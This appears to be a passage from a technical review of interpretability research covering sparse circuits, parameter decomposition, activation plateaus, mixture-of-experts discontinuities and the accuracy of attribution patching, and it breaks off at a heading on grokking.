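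The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block is active on both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the current position, where it determines the type of closing quote.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability.

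These tests don't directly show that removing one circuit spares other tasks. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. In circuits for harder tasks, some nodes still have several roles. But the units are much easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

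Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. Changing the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model's activations made the dense model much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A similar intervention on another task had a weaker effect. This is early evidence that a sparse model can help interpret a dense one.

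### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition looks for modules in the weights of a model that someone has already trained. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements for the parts: they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on any one input, and each is as simple as possible. In practice, researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

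W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each term as a mechanism that reads the direction v_c from the input and writes the direction u_c to the output.

The second requirement makes the preferred split depend on the inputs the model receives as well as on its weights. For example, the matrix that doubles two inputs, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), can be split into one connection for each neuron. It can also be split into a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) plus a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose that the two inputs are always equal in one kind of text and always opposite in another. With the second split, the input (3, 3) gives (6, 6) from the first matrix and (0, 0) from the second, so one part is enough. With the split by neuron, every such input needs both parts.

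*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied a version of this method to a small language model. (This is Dan Braun of the interpretability company Goodfire, not the Braun who studied steering vectors.) Their method also searches for the most harmful ways to ablate parts that are supposedly unnecessary for an input. If even these ablations barely change the output, the parts really are unnecessary. They found this step important for identifying the right parts and think it casts doubt on some circuits that other methods have found. Goodfire reports that about 10,000 parts were enough for the model's 24 weight matrices, including those in attention layers, and that many parts are active in coherent grammatical or semantic contexts.

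Parameter decomposition doesn't make the model slower or weaker, but the analysis takes a lot of computing resources. A part that spans the whole network would take as much memory as the network, so researchers use rank-one parts of single matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such a part takes 8,192 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix. Researchers then have to work out which parts belong together. The method also needs a rule for when each part matters, and this rule isn't among the model's weights.

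In a discussion of the Goodfire work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter explains that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token. More computation may not remove this limit. In the doubling matrix, for example, if the two inputs vary independently, most pairs of inputs need both parts under either split, so nothing favours one split over the other.

### A shared workspace

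In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic reported a different kind of division in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the vocabulary, they averaged over 1,000 texts to find the direction in activation space that most directly makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

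Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. While the model read a question, they swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language, and the model then named the wrong language. When they swapped "Spanish" with "French" and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, swapping number directions changed the model's answer about how many characters a line had, but not where it broke the next line.

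This bears on modularity because it separates two uses of the same information. The swaps are also more specific than an ordinary lesion, because they produce a particular wrong answer, not just worse performance. But the dissociation goes in only one direction. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that disrupts the continuation and spares the report.

The J-space looks more like a common format that many functions read than a module for any one task. Replacing "France" with "China" in it can change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent at once. Of 192 such swaps, with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the expected answer. The researchers explicitly don't claim to have found self-contained processors around the J-space.

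The maps of Saha and colleagues would not isolate the J-space either. There are more word directions than dimensions, so together they may span the whole activation space. The J-space is distinctive because only a few word directions are strongly active at a time, and no rotation or other linear map can turn that pattern into a fixed block of coordinates.

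## Activation plateaus: flat regions with sharp edges inside language models

A function can fail to be smooth in three ways: its slope can change abruptly, forming a kink; its value can change continuously but very steeply over a short stretch; or its value can jump. A steep stretch looks gentle if you zoom in far enough, but a jump stays the same size at any magnification. All three occur in neural networks, and they matter to different degrees for the smoothness assumption.

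### Kinks between linear pieces

A plain network with ReLU activation functions computes a function made of linear pieces, which researchers call linear regions or polytopes. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output changes in proportion to the change in the input, so the gradient predicts it exactly. When a neuron switches, the slope changes.

The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes a network with one input and four neurons per layer in which every layer multiplies the number of pieces by four. Ten such layers contain only 40 neurons but produce about a million pieces. But that network is a special construction. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that in randomly initialised networks, the average number of pieces along a line grows only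 in proportion to the number of neurons. Their experiments suggest that trained networks also stay far below the exponential maximum. Even so, the average distance to the nearest kink shrinks as a network gains neurons, so almost any useful intervention in a large network crosses many kinks.

This need not be a problem, because a long series of kinks that each bend the function slightly is nearly a smooth curve, just as a polygon with 10,000 sides is nearly a circle. Kinks cause trouble when many of them bend the function the same way within a short distance. Many language models have no literal kinks, because they use smooth variants of ReLU.

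### Jumps between experts

True jumps occur in mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models. In place of an MLP block, such a model has several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks k of them for each token. The router gives expert i a score zᵢ, which is a linear function of the activation h. It keeps the k highest scores and computes

output = Σ gᵢEᵢ(h), with gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

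where both sums include only the selected experts.

Suppose that k is 2 and that three experts have scores of 2, 1.001 and 1. The router picks the first two and gives the second a weight of about 0.27. If a tiny change in h raises the third score to 1.002, the third expert replaces the second and takes over its weight. If the second expert's output is 4 and the third's is −1, the total drops by 0.27 × 5, or about 1.3, however small the change in h. The output jumps because the second expert still has a substantial weight when it drops out. If its weight had first fallen to zero, the output would be continuous.

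Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, worked out where these jumps lie. The points where two scores tie at the cutoff form flat boundaries with no volume in activation space, so an activation almost never lies exactly on one. But an activation that drifts at random will eventually cross one with probability 1, and its first crossing will almost surely be a tie between two experts. The regions near ties among more experts are much smaller, since the share of a ball of radius R that lies within a distance ε of a tie among n + 1 experts shrinks like (ε/R)ⁿ.

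Crossing a boundary may take a long time. Tran Huu and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability of crossing one within a given time. If the typical drift in any one direction in that time equals the distance to the nearest boundary, the bound is 32%. If the drift is a third of that distance, the bound is 0.3%.

They demonstrated a jump in a small image classifier that selects 4 of 32 experts. As they took smaller and smaller steps across a boundary, the difference in output didn't shrink. They chose the point because it had a large jump, so the demonstration doesn't show how large jumps usually are. Their remedy is to blend in experts whose scores are just below the cutoff. This lowered a small language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.52 to 34.35, though the model then used an average of 2.5 experts per token instead of 2. When they phased out the blending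 during training, so that the final model used 2 again, its perplexity was still only 34.62.

Rounding errors can change which experts a large language model uses. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems, then ran the same text through a second software engine with the same weights. About 10% of the routers' choices differed between the two engines, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. The average effect on the predictions was small, but more than twice as large as in a comparable model without experts (a KL divergence of 0.0015 against 0.0006). Making the second engine reuse the first one's choices lowered the divergence to 0.00075, so the switches caused most of the difference between the two models. Such discrepancies can make reinforcement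 learning collapse, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that offers the same fix as an option.

Patching and steering change activations far more than rounding errors do. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of their measured effect may therefore come from a switch to different experts.

### From one prompt to another

Dense models, which have no experts to choose between, are continuous, but their outputs can change very steeply in places. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This flat region did not appear when they started from random vectors instead of real activations.

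Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what happens on the way from one real activation to another. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on two prompts and save the activation after the first layer at the last token of each. Call these activations A and B.
2. Run the model on the first prompt again, but replace A with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.
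3. Measure how far the activation after the last layer has moved from where it was in the unmodified run.
4. Divide this distance by the distance at α = 1, so that every curve ends at 1.

If the output moved in proportion to α, the curve would be a straight line with a slope of 1. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve was nearly straight for "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same prompt with "dust" as its last word. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, the output hardly moved at first, then changed sharply, then hardly moved again. The difference in logits between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve, so the sharp change also affected the model's predictions.

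Janiak and colleagues then sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from English books and tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The median curve got steeper with model size and over the course of training. Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight lines, so the plateaus don't come from the architecture alone. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma".

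They conclude that each plateau, which they call a stable region, groups prompts with similar meanings. There is less evidence for this, since only three hand-written pairs of similar prompts support it directly, and the contrast with dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Sampled pairs whose slope never exceeded 1.2 consistently had the same last token but often little else in common, such as "And when the" and "how much I am in the". Pairs whose slope exceeded 10 had different last tokens. After only one layer, the activation at a token may still mostly reflect the token itself. A straight curve is also ambiguous, because dividing by the final distance hides how far the output moved in total.

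### Thousands of switches and one edge

Janiak and colleagues compared these regions with the linear pieces, or polytopes, of a ReLU network. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, they counted the gates (MLP units that scale other units' outputs) whose sign differed between the two ends of the path. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates changed sign, although the output usually made only one sharp change. The researchers infer that one stable region contains many polytopes.

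This inference has a gap, because the count doesn't show where along the path the gates switched. If they all switched at the edge, the regions on either side could each be a single piece. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim counted how many MLP neurons in GPT-2 Large changed sign per unit of distance at each step. In most layers, the rate rose moderately at the edge of the plateau, so the switches were denser there but also occurred elsewhere. This fits the idea that kinks matter when many occur close together.

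Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that each successive layer made the flat parts flatter and the edge sharper. When they held the outputs of the MLP blocks constant along the path, the plateaus disappeared, but holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. Plateaus still appeared in a version of the model that others had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation.

A modest effect in each layer can add up to a sharp edge. Suppose that each layer takes a point that is a fraction x of the way from A to B and moves it to

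3x² − 2x³

One layer moves a point at 0.4 to 0.35, and five layers move it to 0.03. A point at 0.6 is at 0.97 after five layers. No single layer has a slope above 1.5, but the slope of all five together at the midpoint is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. This compounding may explain part of the effect of model size, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. It can't explain differences between the two larger Qwen2 models, which both have 28 layers.

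*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into the residual stream and found a related pattern. Over the following layers, the activations became more similar again to those from an undisturbed run. Later layers add more to the stream, which could by itself raise the similarity by making the injected vector a smaller part of the whole. But the remaining difference along the injected direction also shrank, roughly exponentially, so later layers must have partly cancelled it.

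### Real and artificial activations

Real activations differ from artificial ones in more than their average and spread. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations from the directions of a sparse autoencoder and found that they lacked the plateaus around real ones. In the most recent study, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), the researchers moved along circles through pairs of activations in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed at each point.

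Between two real activations, this speed rose to a peak, which they call a velocity barrier. They also made artificial activations with the same statistics as real ones, for instance by shuffling each coordinate among many activations. These often lay in slow regions too, but two of them usually shared one region, with no barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. Real activations are thus distinctive because the layers keep them apart from each other. A low speed around an activation is not enough to mark it as real.

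### Does the network protect feature directions?

Plateaus could help a network that stores features in superposition by suppressing interference between features that could otherwise grow from layer to layer. Theorists have argued that a network that computes with such features must suppress this interference while letting real features through. If a network corrects errors in this way, a change along one feature's direction should leave the plateau sooner than an equally large change divided between two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

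They took activations from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of 30 short web texts. They rotated each activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold to half the largest movement that the less effective direction could produce alone.

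They then rotated the activations towards mixtures of the two directions. Let x and y be the two parts of the change at which a mixture breaks the plateau, each divided by the size that would break it alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

When p = 2, the curve is a circle, so only the total length of the change matters, and the two directions are no more special than any others in their plane. When p is above 2, the curve bulges outwards between the axes, towards a square. A mixture of the two directions then needs a larger total change to break the plateau than either direction alone, which makes the two directions privileged. As p approaches infinity, each direction gets its own threshold, and the plateau breaks only when the change along one of them is large enough by itself.

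An even mixture breaks the plateau at

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times the size needed for one direction. This is 1 for p = 2, 1.05 for p = 2.3, 1.12 for p = 3 and 1.41 in the limit. A value of 2.3 therefore means that the mixture has to be only about 5% larger. The effect would be greater for errors spread over many features. If the same rule held for an even mixture of 100 directions, which the study didn't test, the change would have to be 35% larger for p = 2.3 and more than twice as large for p = 3.

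Also, p = 2 isn't enough for superposition. Even if the network is more sensitive along some directions than others, p = 2 gives an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid in n dimensions has only n axes, so it can't single out many more than n feature directions.

The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (difference between matched prompts) | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
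| Most active sparse autoencoder directions | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO (found by maximising the downstream effect) | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

The contrastive directions came from 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. The researchers used the 318 pairs whose directions barely overlapped. The most informative control is the difference between unrelated prompts, because the researchers computed these directions the same way but without a shared concept. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

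The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across these models and other variations, such as different layers and thresholds, the medians ranged from 2.11 to 2.50. They tested sparse autoencoder directions only in their main model, Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues named the Gemma family as an exception, but the contrastive result is unlikely to be peculiar to Gemma, since it held in five other models.

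A mixture might also need a larger change because the effects of its two directions partly cancel out. If the response were perfectly linear and the two effects had a cosine similarity of −0.1, an even mixture would need to be about 5% larger, as with p = 2.3. But if one direction were reversed, the effects would reinforce each other, so such interactions should lower p about as often as they raise it. They could explain individual high values, but not easily a median of 2.30 over 318 pairs when the controls have medians close to 2.

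Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested the method on a toy network whose features are known, which uses 1,024 neurons to denoise between 4,096 and 16,384 features. True feature directions gave values of p between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave values between 2.3 and 2.6. So the values for language models may be low because the candidate directions only approximate the features.

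The toy network has random weights and two tuned constants, so it doesn't show that training produces error correction. Researchers disagree about whether small trained networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the dispute over a network with 50 neurons that has to compute 100 features. One group argued that the usual version mostly uses a shortcut. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replied in another paper that the network does compute in superposition if its training penalises large errors more heavily.

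A value above 2 doesn't identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also consider that plateaus might instead occur because later layers return activations to a curved surface where real activations lie. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's 2024 report argued that linear features in a correctly working model would produce the same results, with or without superposition.

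### Linear features without a smooth response

If the output changed linearly with the activation, its squared distance from the starting point would be a quadratic function of the change, and p would be 2 for every pair of directions, apart from the cancellation just described. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could find privileged directions only because the response isn't linear. Their result therefore counts against smoothness and in favour of feature directions.

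Finlayson and colleagues used the plateaus to choose the steering strength. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese along a difference-of-means direction. For each token, they moved the activation along this direction to the point in the next plateau where the output changed least. On web text, the model's top prediction was a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the improvement was smaller, from 11.2% to 10.6%. The direction was still useful, but the right distance along it depended on where the edges were. Choosing the best strength for each token with hindsight would have lowered the rates to 3.9% on web text and 4.4% on Wikipedia, so the point where the output changes least is often not the best place to stop.

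## Gradients as a substitute for experiments

Attribution patching depends directly on the smoothness assumption, because it uses a gradient to predict the effect of a patch that is usually large.

### Saliency maps

Gradients first became popular as explanations of image classifiers. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to each pixel and displayed the result as a heatmap called a saliency map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

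Such maps are fragile, and two nearly identical photographs can get the same score but very different maps. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) notes that raw gradients are often noisy, especially in large networks. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) shows how this can happen. The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope vary between −9 and 11, and moving x by about 0.003 can take the slope from one extreme to the other.

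Averaging helps. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, average along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual image x. Pixel i gets the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

and the scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). A pixel whose gradient is zero at the photograph itself still gets credit for what it contributed on the way there.

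### From pixels to components

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for each component on each pair of prompts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position separately. At 1,000 runs per second, patching them all for a single pair of prompts would take a month.

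Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a shortcut. Let L(h) be some measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between the logits of two answers, as a function of one component's activation h. Its Taylor expansion is

L(h′) = L(h) + (h′ − h)·∇L(h) + terms of second and higher order

Dropping the later terms gives the estimate

effect of replacing h by h′ ≈ (h′ − h)·∇L(h)

The gradient method takes less computation because backpropagation computes the gradient for every activation in one backward pass from the output. For all components at once, one forward pass on the original prompt gives h, one forward pass on the other prompt gives h′, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives ∇L(h). Each component then needs only one dot product.

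### A saturated attention weight

Suppose an attention head can attend to only two positions, and the first has a score that is higher by d. Softmax gives the first position a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

At d = 6 the weight is 0.9975 and the slope of the curve, w(1 − w), is only 0.0025. If a patch lowers the difference to 0, the gradient predicts a change of −0.015, but the weight actually falls to 0.5, a change of −0.4975. The estimate is too small by a factor of 34, so a component that controls this weight would look unimportant. Gradient estimates can also be too small on activation plateaus, because the output is flat around the starting point there too.

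The opposite patch starts at d = 0, where the slope is 0.25, and increases d to 6. The gradient predicts a change of 1.5, which is three times the true change and impossible because the weight can't exceed 1. The error depends on which of the two prompts we use to compute the gradient.

### Weak estimates and good circuits

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the method to edges. An edge is the output of one component as it enters a later one. They estimated the effect of every edge and kept the edges with the largest effects in absolute value. They compared the result with that of ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges by actual patching, on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had mapped. The gradient method recovered the known circuits best on two of the tasks.

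But the estimates themselves were poor. On one task, in which a small model completed Python docstrings, the R² between estimated and true effects was only 0.27.

Both results can hold because finding a circuit only requires separating the edges that matter from the rest. Suppose a network has 20 edges, four of which form the circuit. Those four have true effects of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and estimated effects of 1, 2, 4 and 1, while the other 16 have true and estimated effects of zero. R² is then 0.27, as in the real comparison, but the four edges with the largest estimates are the four in the circuit. Real scores can look somewhat like this. On indirect object identification (IOI), only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25.

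The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take as a sign that the method overestimates effects by a factor of about two. This is doubtful as a general claim, because the slope of an ordinary regression line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here was √0.27, or 0.52, so the true and estimated effects must have varied by about the same amount. In the example with 20 edges, the slope is 0.52 even though the true and estimated effects are the same set of numbers. The method did overestimate the effects of a few outlying edges. When Syed and colleagues moved those activations gradually towards their new values, the effect grew more and more slowly, so the gradient at the start was too steep.

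The choice of L can also make the method fail completely. If L is the KL divergence between the original and the patched predictions, it is zero before any patch and can't be negative. The original activation is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so the method estimates an effect of zero for every component. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the logit difference.

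### Finding the components that gradients miss

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that had low gradient estimates. Overestimating an unimportant component does less harm, because researchers can patch the top candidates exactly and discard those that turn out not to matter. Components left off the shortlist don't get this check. Their improved method, AtP\*, makes two corrections.

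One deals with saturated attention. When a patch changes a query or key, AtP\* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

effect ≈ (w′ − w)·∇L(w)

In the example above, w′ − w is now −0.4975 instead of −0.015. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other correction deals with cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers. In a network with 12 layers, blocking the layer that carries the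 indirect effect gives 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 1.1 / 11 = 0.1. It matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the larger estimate gives the component a better chance of making the shortlist.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The plain version found the most important components with less compute than every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* missed fewer important components than the plain version. Most of the improvement for attention came from recalculating the attention weights. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They tested how well the estimates rank components, but not how close the estimates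 are to the true effects.

### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients work for components as well as for pixels. In the saturation example, dividing the path from d = 6 to d = 0 into three equal parts and taking the slope at the midpoint of each gives 0.0066, 0.0452 and 0.1966. Multiplying each slope by the step of −2 and adding the results gives −0.4969, almost exactly the true change.

However, each component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that computing ten gradients for every attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with 8 billion parameters. EAP-IG, one of the two methods that Li and Subramani used to extract circuits, needs much less computation because it moves everything along the path at once, so the same few backward passes serve all components. But it computes gradients in a network where many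 activations have changed together, whereas activation patching changes only one.

### Relevance patching

Jafari and colleagues' relevance patching needs only one backward pass, but it replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Li and Subramani describe this as a replacement model with the same forward pass and a modified backward pass.

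The activation function GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. Relevance patching treats this factor as a constant in the backward pass, along with the divisor in each normalisation step. At x = −0.75 the slope of GELU is almost zero, so attribution patching predicts that raising x to 1 will barely change the output. The factor there is 0.227, so relevance patching predicts a change of 1.75 × 0.227, or 0.40. The true change is 1.01.

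Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. Each cell of the table gives two correlations with the true effects, the first for attribution patching and the second for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
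| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Attribution patching usually does well on attention outputs but is useless for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. Relevance patching fixes most of this problem, but not in Qwen2-7B, the largest model compared, so it is unclear how well it would work in larger ones. It also requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture. It doesn't settle which circuit is right either, since Li and Subramani found that relevance patching and EAP-IG often select different components for the same task.

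### The second-order term

Zhang and Wang instead keep the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = h′ − h, their estimate is

effect ≈ δ·∇L(h) + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. Differentiating the single number δ·∇L gives Hδ without computing the whole matrix, so a corrected estimate takes two backward passes per component.

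The Hessian depends on the whole network after the component. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature it measures and the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

In the saturation example, the second-order term adds −0.044, which brings the estimate to −0.059. This is still far from −0.4975, because the curve is so flat at d = 6 that even its curvature there gives little information about its shape near 0. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K smaller steps and apply the formula at each, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, the estimate in the example is −0.488.

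The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps | Path average, ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, comparing years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
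| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |

Five steps usually help a lot on IOI, but a single step more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for the expansion. On the facts task, the error stays around 40% with either method. This is odd, because the average gradient along a component's path must converge to the true effect as the number of points grows. Perhaps the output changes so steeply somewhere along the path that ten points are too few to capture the change.

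Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components with a high reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A high score means the estimate is unreliable. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it to 12th. On IOI in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged heads kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

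The weak point of this proposal is the compute it needs. The score contains the second-order term, so calculating the score already gives the correction, and the 28% figure does not seem to account for this. An exact patch takes one forward pass per component, which normally needs less compute than two backward passes and has no approximation error. The analysis explains why estimates fail, but measuring the effects seems simpler for a short list of suspect components.

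In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that on a single prompt, the estimation errors for many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to all the estimates they haven't checked. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using all the exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

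The error in a component's estimate also tends to be similar across prompts, so averaging over prompts doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues learned each component's average error from a few prompts and added it to the component's average estimate on other prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

### Two robot controllers

Even the ranking can be wrong. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing words with synonyms, swapping directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text. For each layer in the part of the model that generates movements, they then estimated how much the attention output contributed to the error in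 the predicted movements. They checked some layers by exact patching.

The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). The worst cases in π0.5 were directions whose estimated effects had the wrong sign. At four layers these estimates were also far too small in magnitude, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. Someone who used the estimates to choose which layers to examine would have skipped some that mattered. Leaving out the directions with the wrong sign raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251.

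Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation effect, and note that the estimates were often worst in early layers, which have more of the network after them. The measure of behaviour, a squared error, may also have contributed, because its gradient vanishes at a perfect prediction, much like that of the KL divergence. But they used the same measure for GR00T, where the estimates were good, so it can't be the whole explanation. The two models differ in too many ways to say which difference is responsible.

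### When an estimate is enough

A first-order estimate is reasonably safe for screening small components if exact patches then confirm the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for heads and neurons but are less sure about whole layers, where a patch changes more at once. In an unfamiliar model, it makes sense to first patch a random sample of components, including some with low estimates, and check whether the estimates match the exact effects. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the components outside the shortlist, which gives a statistical upper limit on the effects they could have missed.

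Claims about the size or sign of an effect require an exact intervention. Claims that a component plays no role require one too, because saturated or cancelling components also produce low gradient estimates.

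## Sudden changes during training: grokking, induction heads and hidden breakthroughs

The loss of a language model usually falls smoothly during training. If the model's internal structure builds up gradually too, each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) should resemble the next, and a small model should show roughly what a somewhat larger one will do. Developers rely on the resemblance between checkpoints when they test one and then continue training. Barez and colleagues warn that such tests offer limited assurance about the final model if a capability can appear after a little more training.

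### Grokking

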